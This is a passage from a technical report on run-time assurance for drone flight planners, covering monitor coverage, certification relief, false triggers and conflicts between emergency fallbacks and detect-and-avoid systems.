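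Like the acceptance check, a shield cannot protect the aircraft from a closed area that is missing from its map.

### Whether a monitor relieves the planner of certification

Run-time assurance is attractive mainly because engineers may not have to certify the planner to the usual standard. ASTM says the approach can allow them to use parts whose source code is unavailable, and to upgrade the complex function with few changes to the original approval. This could save a great deal of work for a replanner that changes every few months.

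The objection is that safety then depends more heavily on the trusted parts. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) models a drone swarm with a separate safety monitor and a target of one hazardous failure per 10 million flight hours. The design can meet the target in theory, but only if the monitor's coverage, the share of faults it handles, exceeds 0.9991. It can therefore miss fewer than one fault in about 1,100.

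Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would require the monitor to catch about 3,300 independent, representative faults without missing any. In a simple model where every missed fault causes a hazardous failure, the rest of the system would also have to have no more than one fault per 9,000 flight hours. The monitor allows the planner to be much less reliable than it would otherwise need to be, but the planner must still be fairly reliable.

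How much work the monitor saves depends on what it checks.

| Property | What the monitor has to trust | Compared with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft stays inside a geofence | The boundary, its position and its speed | Much simpler |
| It keeps clear of obstacles | Sensors that detect cranes, cables and ropes | Simpler logic, but the same sensing problem |
| The new route is no riskier than the old one | Population, wind, battery, traffic and landing sites | Nearly as complex |

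The case for relief is strong for a geofence. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a DLR study of low-altitude cargo flights in which the aircraft ends its flight if it violates a geofence, so that it does not fly over populated areas. This fallback is acceptable because the aircraft operates over unpopulated land, but a city drone has no fallback this simple.

The case for monitoring is weakest when the replanner replaces a safe route with an unsafe one, because a geofence monitor cannot detect this if the aircraft stays inside the fence. A monitor that compares the two routes needs most of the replanner's data and some of its calculations. Checking a proposed route is still easier than searching for one, but the data used in the check needs the same assurance as the check itself.

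False triggers also reduce safety. Suppose a monitor starts an unneeded fallback on one flight in 1,000, and 1% of those fallbacks end in an accident. That adds 10 accidents per million flights, none caused by the planner. Certification therefore has to cover the rate of false triggers and the safety of the fallback, as well as missed dangers.

### Conflicts with detect and avoid

Many aircraft with a fallback will also have to carry a detect and avoid system. *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) finds that Europe requires one for certified operations and for those in the middle risk category, apart from flights in the class with the lowest risk of meeting other aircraft. The fallback and the detect and avoid system can both take control from the planner, and they may command opposite maneuvers.

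If the multirotor's battery monitor triggers an immediate landing while a helicopter is passing below, the descent would take the multirotor towards the helicopter. Hovering can be just as dangerous if the helicopter is at the same height. The conflict can also start with detect and avoid, when it steers the multirotor towards a geofence and the geofence monitor triggers a landing.

ASTM's standard permits several run-time assurance systems on one aircraft provided they do not compete to control the same output. A fallback and an avoidance manoeuvre both control the flight path, so the design needs a single place that chooses between them. Nagarajan and colleagues say the designer must provide clear priority logic when there are several monitors, but the standard does not prescribe it. They list the choice between monitors and fallbacks as a problem for further research.

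A fixed ranking works badly here. With 200 seconds of battery left and a helicopter 10 seconds away, the multirotor should avoid the helicopter and then land. If avoiding it takes 20 seconds, 180 remain for the landing. Langley's ranking had no entry for other aircraft, and under its top priority the multirotor would have started descending at once. A better rule would be to deal first with the danger that will become unavoidable soonest, provided that this leaves time for the others. The rule fails when two deadlines coincide, for example if the only way past the helicopter crosses the geofence. Designers have to decide in advance which limit the aircraft should break in such cases.

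In 2024, Ancel and colleagues studied coordination with detect and avoid in simulations and flight tests. They were also looking at whether machine learning could balance safety and efficiency better than fixed rules, which are easier to assure but less flexible. A learned arbiter would itself be a complex function, so it would need a trusted monitor too.

Other NASA-supported flights will test some of the same emergencies. Demonstrations planned under a contract with Reliable Robotics include lost radio links, detect and avoid with visual observers, and poor or missing GPS, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *NASA, Reliable Robotics Contract Advances UAS Integration Near Airports and Contingency Operations*. Test teams also have to combine these events to expose conflicts between fallbacks. For example, a lost link could send the aircraft home through another aircraft's path.
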